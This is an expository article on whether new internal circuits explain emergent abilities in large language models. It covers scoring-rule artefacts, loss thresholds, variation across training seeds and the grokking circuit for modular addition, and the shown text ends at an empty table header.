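# Do newly formed circuits explain emergent abilities in large language models?

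## The claim that new abilities come from new circuits

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers improve these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Overall prediction improves steadily as a result, but particular abilities do not always. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. The ability to do sums with four and five digits appeared only in the 175-billion-parameter version. OpenAI trained every version the same way, to predict text, with no separate lessons in arithmetic.

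In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected this case and dozens of others and gave "emergent abilities" its usual definition. They saw "few compelling explanations" for these abilities. One possible explanation comes from researchers who study how trained networks work internally. They propose that the larger model has formed a circuit, an internal mechanism for solving the task in general, while the smaller model has no such mechanism or relies on memorized examples.

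### Jumps across scale and jumps during training

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays at the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs. Extrapolation fails, for example, on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

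Some writers use "emergent" more broadly. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls every ability of a neural network emergent, since developers design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. The argument about circuits concerns the narrower sense, which refers to scale. Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, which usually grow together. The threshold for a given ability can also shift, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

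The definition of an emergent ability refers only to jumps across scale, which are sharp rises in a score between one model size (or compute budget) and the next. A single model can also improve sharply partway through its training, which is a jump during training. Both kinds occur in a simple copying task. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models that comes with checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points in its training. They took five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs at each size. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters. In the copying task, the model saw a sequence that ended in 9, then the same sequence again as far as 8, and had to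 supply the 9.

Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within a single run, the probability the model gave to the right answer stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This jump came at different times for different seeds and, on average, earlier in larger models.

A jump during training can thus produce a jump with model size. If larger models make the jump sooner, then after a fixed amount of training more of the large models than of the small ones will have made it, and someone who compares only the finished models will see an ability that comes with size. But a jump during one model's training does not show that the ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because smaller models may make the same jump. Most of the evidence about circuits has this limitation,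 since it comes from following single models through training, whereas the claim is about differences between models of different sizes.

### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The higher a token's logit is relative to the others, the more probable the token. The training loss measures how poorly the model predicts the training text. It is the average, over the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one hundredth. Training repeatedly changes every parameter slightly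 in the direction that lowers the loss.

Many developers also use weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training then minimises as

prediction loss + α × ½ × P²

where P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters) and α sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other. Once a model gets its training examples right, still higher logits for the right answers will lower the prediction loss further, but higher logits usually take larger parameters, and those raise the penalty. A mechanism that produces high logits from small parameters therefore has an advantage, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

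Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and takes in information from those with high weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The layers also contain blocks of artificial neurons, usually called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

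A circuit is a set of components inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it can continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the later head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "sat". Attention-only models with a single layer do not form induction heads because the later head has to read the earlier head's output.

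Researchers use the word "circuit" in different ways. Varma and colleagues count only mechanisms that run all the way from the input to the logits, while *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) equates circuits with subnetworks or "weight structures". In the loosest sense, some circuit produces everything a network does, so the claim that new abilities come from new circuits is trivially true. The claim is informative only when someone can identify the circuit's components and state what they compute.

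### Memorising, generalising and grokking

An induction head works whatever the two tokens are. A network could also complete the sentence about the cat by storing the fact that "sat" tends to follow "cat", but that wouldn't help with word pairs that weren't in its training data. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, shows the same difference. On a clock with 113 hours there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Suppose the training data contain 30% of them. A memorising circuit stores the answers to those sums and fails on the rest, while a generalising circuit computes the rule and gets every sum right. Both get the training sums right, so researchers tell them apart by testing on sums left out of training.

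Small networks sometimes switch from memorising to generalising long after they seem to have finished learning. Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported this behaviour and called it grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums in addition modulo 113. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-back sums changed little for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Varma and colleagues attribute such a switch to a generalising circuit that is slower to learn than the memorising one but more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

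GPT-3's arithmetic resembles grokking. A model that had only stored sums from its training text would get those right and miss most others, while a model with a working procedure for adding digits would get nearly all of them right. But grokking is a jump during the training of one small network, and the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic appears as models get larger.

### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

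The full claim is that a model acquires an emergent ability when it forms a circuit that solves the task in general, and that this circuit displaces memorisation because it is more efficient. Few researchers have asserted both parts outright for large language models, and the works that people most often cite in support make cautious claims.

Olsson and colleagues offer "preliminary and indirect evidence" that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They describe their evidence as causal for small attention-only models and correlational for larger models with MLPs. They say less about emergence than later citations might suggest. They list GPT-3's sudden gain in arithmetic and grokking as related discontinuities, and liken their own finding to grokking "in that it occurs over the course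 of training", but they do not offer a circuit for the arithmetic. They also see induction heads form in models of every size they trained with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. Since small models form these heads too, their presence alone does not explain why GPT-3's gain in arithmetic appeared only in larger models.

Nanda and colleagues begin with emergence in general, grouping together new abilities that come from more parameters, data or training steps. They claim to have supplied "a proof of concept for using mechanistic interpretability to understand emergent behavior" (mechanistic interpretability is the reverse-engineering of trained networks). Their network solves one task with one circuit. They point out that larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits on much harder tasks. They also have no general method for predicting when a jump will occur.

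*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the circuit explanation of grokking to the abilities of large language models. Huang and colleagues apply the idea that memorising and generalising circuits compete to models of different sizes, and then train small networks on a rule and a set of arbitrary facts at the same time. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, also mixes memorising and generalising, since the model has to store facts about the world while it picks up general skills. They conclude that this mixture "can be one important reason" for emergent abilities, which leaves room for other reasons.

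The most direct statement comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who write that learning the right attention patterns drives the emergence of capabilities in language models. Their account differs from the efficiency explanation because it does not depend on memorisation. The right pattern is hard to find, and a model fails until it finds it. Evidence for their view would support the part of the claim about new circuits but would neither support nor weaken the part about efficiency.

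The general idea has become common. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, presents emergent abilities as phase transitions in training, or abrupt changes in how the model works. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* treats competition between circuits as "a fundamental aspect of language model training", but describes the acquisition of skills as "mostly unpredictable" so far.

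### Four conditions

For new circuits to explain a given emergent ability, four things have to hold.

1. The jump survives a continuous score. Some tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer, and Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) relates the argument that such scoring can make steady improvement look like a leap. If the leap disappears under a finer score, a circuit may still explain how the model does the task, but there is no sudden event left for the circuit's formation to explain.

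2. A mechanism appears or takes over at the same point. A circuit might be absent before the jump, or it might already exist in a weak form while something else determines the output. Either would fit the claim. "The same point" can only be as exact as the checkpoints allow. For most of training the Pythia checkpoints lie 1,000 steps apart, and in the larger models of Olsson and colleagues each checkpoint comes at roughly twice the step number of the one before, so two changes that seem simultaneous could be some way apart.

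3. Adding or removing the mechanism changes the ability. A great deal changes inside a network at any stage of training, and a circuit that forms on time may be a bystander. Researchers test for this by ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing whether the ability suffers, and by patching, which means copying an internal state from one run or checkpoint into another. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, take attention patterns from just after a jump and insert them into the checkpoint just before it. Ablation shows whether the model needs the component, and patching shows whether the component is enough to bring the ability about.

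4. Something about scale explains why larger models acquire the mechanism. An account could meet the other conditions in a single model and still not explain an emergent ability. There are several candidates. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many successive steps may need a network with about as many layers. Huang and colleagues point to the burden of memorising, which takes up more of a small model's capacity, and Baherwani and colleagues to the speed and reliability with which larger models learn attention patterns. Size does not obviously favour generalising circuits, however, because a larger model also has more room to memorise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, who compare how long small transformers take to memorise and to generalise, still call the effect of model capacity on grokking "an open question".

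## Scaling curves: scoring rules and differences between training runs

A newly formed circuit can explain a sudden gain only if the gain really was sudden, and the evidence for that comes mostly from scaling curves, which plot test score against model scale. Wei and colleagues plotted eight such curves for models from five families. Each point is one finished model, and the horizontal axis shows, on a logarithmic scale, how much computation was used to train it.

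Four of the graphs show tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On arithmetic, the curve for LaMDA, a Google model, has the same shape as GPT-3's but turns upwards at 68 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. The curves turn upwards at around the same sizes for three other tasks: turning phonetic notation into ordinary spelling, unscrambling the letters of a word, and answering questions in Persian. Another graph shows results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

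Each model family has only a handful of sizes, so a steep line between two points could be a jump or steady progress through sizes that nobody trained. Wei and colleagues also suspected that scoring rules played some part. They rescored six BIG-Bench tasks by the loss on the correct answer, calculated the same way as the training loss, and found that this loss improved even among small models whose official scores stayed near chance. They still considered the scoring rule "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice and so can't lose credit for a partly correct answer.

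### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), took the suspicion much further. They start from the fact that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the model grows. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with α below zero, the loss per token is roughly

loss = (N / c)^α

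and the probability of producing the right token is p = e^(−loss). Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the mark is

exact match ≈ p^L

A rule that counts the wrong tokens gives a different quantity:

expected errors ≈ L × (1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens the results are as follows.

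| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

For five-token answers, raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token per answer on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 42. For ten-token answers, the same increases add about 3 and 32 points.

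A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 will get a five-token answer fully right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, which would lead a reader of the graph to conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that assuming independent errors is a simplification, since a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits of a long addition. They therefore checked the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the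 number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match.

This is a strong result for arithmetic, the best-known emergent ability, but it comes from only a few models. None has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a real jump inside that range would look like a smooth rise.

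For other abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published scores. They found that more than 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules in use, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores come from those two rules. The remaining 8% appeared under two other rules, and the count doesn't show whether they would still appear under a continuous score. Selection is also a problem, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families. That gives nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few of those curves may look abrupt by chance.

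Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, the curve bent sharply. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can produce an apparent jump, but not that one did so in any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

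### Replies to the mirage argument

Several researchers responded in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. Jason Wei argued that exact match is the right rule for arithmetic because only the correct answer is useful. That is a fair point about what models can do for people, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happened that a new circuit could explain. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues do not predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in practice. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps persist with continuous scores or on tasks that take a single step.

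Single-step tasks are the harder case for the mirage argument, since the p^L formula doesn't apply to them. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a different mechanism for these tasks. A model earns a full mark on a multiple-choice question if it gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general pattern, in which a binary score flips when a continuous score crosses a threshold. This can produce a jump on one question, but a test score is an average over many. If the questions differ in difficulty, models will cross the threshold on some of them at a much smaller size than on others, and the average will rise gradually. Thresholding makes the average jump sharply only if models cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and that coincidence would need its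 own explanation.

To test their account of multiple choice, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped and replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The jumps disappeared. The strongest challenge to that result comes from a study that found jumps of its own.

### Abilities that appear below a threshold of loss

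Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens, and gave each checkpoint 12 tests. On each test, the scores from all three models fell along one curve, so models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size.

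On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems. On these, all three models stayed at guessing level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to difficulty. The reading test RACE has a format much like MMLU's, with multiple-choice exam questions and worked examples, but its answers are in the passage the model has just read, and scores on it rose smoothly.

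They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold, then started to rise. The Brier score adds up, for each question, the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for each of the others), so lower is better. It fell even before the threshold, which seems to support the mirage argument.

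Du and colleagues reply that a model's Brier score can fall without the model getting better at the task. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always picks option A with complete certainty is right a quarter of the time. It scores 0 on those questions and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Neither has learned which answers go with which questions, so a drop from 1.5 to 0.75 reflects only a loss of misplaced confidence. Du and colleagues' models scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

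They applied the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA result. In their reconstruction, only the largest LaMDA model beat a uniform guesser on the four tasks that had seemed to improve smoothly, so the jump remained. The reconstruction depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this work as shifting the question from whether a score is continuous to what baseline it should be compared with.

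A related objection applies to the loss on the correct answer, the measure that Wei and colleagues had used. As a small model gets better at language generally, it may give higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers. The loss on the correct answer then falls even though the model is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On multiple-choice tasks, an early fall in that loss is therefore weak evidence that the ability is developing gradually.

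Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Their definition can reproduce jumps across scale. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size will remove, and N₀ and α are constants, with α positive here. If the ability appears once the loss drops below a threshold η, then it appears in models with at least

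N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Different data or longer training will move that size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got past the threshold on MMLU after a very long training run, although GPT-3 models several times its size had not beaten guessing. Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar: on 14 BIG-Bench tasks a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not.

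The evidence for a threshold has some gaps. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only on MMLU and C-Eval. On the two maths tests they used exact match on the final answer, so the flat stretch there may partly be the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. None of Du and colleagues' 28 runs of smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four hard tests, so the evidence for the threshold comes from following only three models through training. Performance in those models also rises gradually after the flat stretch, and the change looks much less abrupt than the one in GPT-3's arithmetic.

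More recent work has also found abrupt changes under continuous scores. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models whose behaviour on a specially designed set of tests swings back and forth during pretraining, even when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The same models were stable on ten common datasets. These changes occur during training rather than across scale, but they show that scoring thresholds can't explain every sudden change in behaviour.

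### Many training runs at the same size

Each point on a scaling curve usually comes from a single training run. If another run at the same size would have scored differently, part of the curve's shape is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds to measure how large that part can be.

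The researchers used two tasks that test whether a model can handle longer problems than it saw in training. In the addition task, the training sums had numbers of up to 35 digits and the test sums had numbers of 40 digits. The model wrote its answer starting with the units, and the problems included markers for the position of each digit. Earlier research had found that transformers can manage longer sums with these aids. In the counting task, a model given "5, 9" had to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. The researchers trained 200 models at each size for addition and 250 for counting, and varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

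At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one doing well on the longer problems and the other doing badly, with few runs in between. A scaling curve made from one run per size therefore depends heavily on which runs it includes. Zhao and colleagues made curves by joining runs that shared a seed number, and scored each curve for abruptness by dividing its total rise by its typical step from one size to the next. On counting, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve, with a flat line and then a leap, while seed 205 gave a nearly straight climb. There is nothing special about seed 93, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

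Suppose every training run either fails and scores 0% or succeeds and scores 90%, and that larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 22.5% | 0% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| D | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| E (largest) | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The chance of success rises by 15 or 20 percentage points at every step, and the average score rises just as evenly, but the most common score stays at zero for three sizes and then jumps to 90%. Someone who trains a single model at each size won't see either column exactly. With these numbers, about half of the resulting five-point curves will show one clean jump, and only about two-fifths of those jumps will fall between C and D. In nearly all the other curves, at least one larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

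The real addition models behaved much like this. The most common accuracy jumped at a particular width or depth, while the average accuracy rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the longer sums right. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both improved gradually, except for a sudden change between two and three layers.

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a continuous score. For each sum, they took the model's loss on the answer token it predicted worst, then averaged across sums. They chose the worst token because even a wrong answer has mostly correct digits, so averaging over all its tokens would hide the errors. The runs still formed two clusters. This score is continuous but still nonlinear, since one badly predicted digit determines it, so this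 result alone doesn't fully answer Schaeffer and colleagues.

In the smallest models, no run could do the longer sums. A group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, even though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had seen in training.

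There may thus be two size thresholds, one below which no run can learn the rule and a larger one at which a typical run does. Researchers who do one run per size will usually find something near the larger threshold and may mistake it for a limit on what smaller models can represent. On the counting task, making the models wider even lowered their average accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept getting better.

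### Evidence from a language model and from grammar

Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models behave in the same way, using the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training a language model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so they took the finished models, replaced the final attention layer and the output head (the part that turns the model's internal state into logits) with random values, and trained all the parameters further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They made 80 randomised copies for each comparison, although an appendix gives only 20 for the different data mixtures with the larger model.

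When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. Copies of the larger model consistently scored that high with only 10% MMLU text, and formed two clusters when they had less.

The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU. For the smaller model at the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. A single-peaked distribution would produce a departure as large as the one they found less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The poor performers, which all had nearly 0% accuracy, split into additional groups when measured by loss. This is better evidence against a pure scoring effect than the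 addition result, because sceptics recommend continuous measures like loss.

But the two clusters differ mainly in whether a copy has learned the format of a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. A model that guesses among four options gets 25%, so a score near zero means that it isn't producing valid answers. Some of the better copies had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge, but these results don't show that knowledge or reasoning appears all at once.

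All the copies share the same pretrained layers below the replaced parts, so the experiment shows how randomness affects relearning in a model that is already mostly trained. Independent pretraining runs might differ more, or in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also trained the larger model for five passes through the text and the smaller one for only two, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

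In a third experiment, they trained models from scratch on English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. The model only had to copy the other training sentences, and the researchers varied how many of these had the nested structure that favours the correct rule. They used 80 seeds for each combination of size and data.

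With 90% nested sentences, three-layer models formed a single group at around 70% accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Among six-layer models, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. These two clusters again appeared with a continuous score, and the dip test again supported them. The models that scored 0% had also generalised, because they applied the simpler rule to every new sentence. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, but their size did not determine which rule they followed.

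Some of this is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Across Zhao and colleagues' 80 runs, training loss formed one smooth peak, but MMLU scores formed separate clusters. Runs with similar overall loss therefore seem to have ended up with different abilities. Both results may hold if loss determines the chance that a model acquires an ability. Du and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much runs with the same configuration vary.

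It is also unclear how much of this applies to GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Luck may explain why one model could add and a slightly smaller one could not. It is a less convincing explanation for the results on MMLU, where GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all failed at around 10 billion parameters and all succeeded at much larger sizes. Three model families are unlikely to show this pattern unless the larger models are much more likely to succeed.

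### From scores to circuits

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, an ability may still depend on a discrete circuit. In the made-up example, the average score rises evenly, yet every model either has the ability or lacks it. One model's score can also rise evenly when a test mixes questions that depend on different circuits, even if each circuit forms abruptly. Some theories likewise describe the smooth fall in overall loss as the sum of many small steps. But the smooth curve for GPT-3's arithmetic does remove the main reason for supposing that a new circuit appeared at 13 billion parameters. A circuit for addition might have been improving well below that size, or might have been present in much smaller models that made too many errors to complete a sum.

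Du and colleagues' threshold is more favourable to the circuit explanation, because the change in performance remains even with a continuous score. All three of their models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, began to improve at about the same loss, so within that range the explanation can't be that only a large network has room for the circuit. Anyone proposing a circuit would have to identify what a model must have learned by the time its loss reaches 2.2, and explain why MMLU depends on it while RACE does not.

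If training either finds a circuit or misses it, runs should fall into two clusters. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that capabilities compete for limited capacity in a small model, and that the starting parameters and the order of the data influence which ones the model learns. However, they did not look inside the networks, and clusters in a score cannot identify the mechanism. Runs in both clusters may have learned a working rule, as in the grammar experiment, or the failed runs may lack only one component of the right circuit. A low-scoring run has not necessarily memorised its training examples either. The one-layer counting models, for example, could have been using a procedure that works only up to a certain length.

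To choose between these possibilities, researchers need to compare the internal workings of successful and failed runs, as Baherwani and colleagues have begun to do with Pythia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, accepts that some jumps are real under continuous scores but lists as an open question which of them reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

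## Small networks whose circuits have been worked out

Researchers can inspect every parameter of a small network throughout its training on one task and work out which mechanism produces the answers. Much of this work uses the tasks on which OpenAI researchers first noticed grokking.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table of results, like a multiplication table, and tested them on the missing entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x/y means the number n for which n × y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.

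The network was trained on half of this table and got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 steps (updates of the parameters). It barely improved on the other entries until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

The delay grew quickly when the network had fewer examples. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries available, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training, although the division run described above used none. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised, even with 95% of the entries, so training does not always find an exact rule when one exists.

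When Power and colleagues plotted the output layer of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. Nanda and colleagues later worked out how such a network uses the circle to add.

### Addition as rotation

Their one-layer network for addition modulo 113 had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it with weight decay. It adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then another, like the hand of a clock. The calculation has four steps.

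1. The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.

2. The attention heads and neurons multiply the coordinates of a and b to get the coordinates of their sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

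sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The total is the logit for c.

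A clock with seven hours is small enough to work by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 on this clock. With frequency 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 then gives

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are also the coordinates of 2, since 9 and 2 are the same point on the circle. Comparing that point with each possible answer, and repeating the calculation with frequency 2, gives these scores:

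| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers come close. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

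With 113 hours, a wrong answer can score much closer to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network works this way, and few circuits in any network have been identified as completely. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons respond mostly to a single frequency. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the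 neurons' sines and cosines reach the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Four more networks trained with other random seeds learned the same procedure with different frequencies.

### A gradual circuit and a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure how much of the circuit was present earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change more smoothly than the network's performance and show how far it has got. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. It is low if the network relies on memorising the training sums, and rises as the network comes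 to depend on the circuit.

The network processed all of its training sums at every step, so each step was one pass through the data. Its training divides into three phases.

| Phase | Training steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on held-back sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
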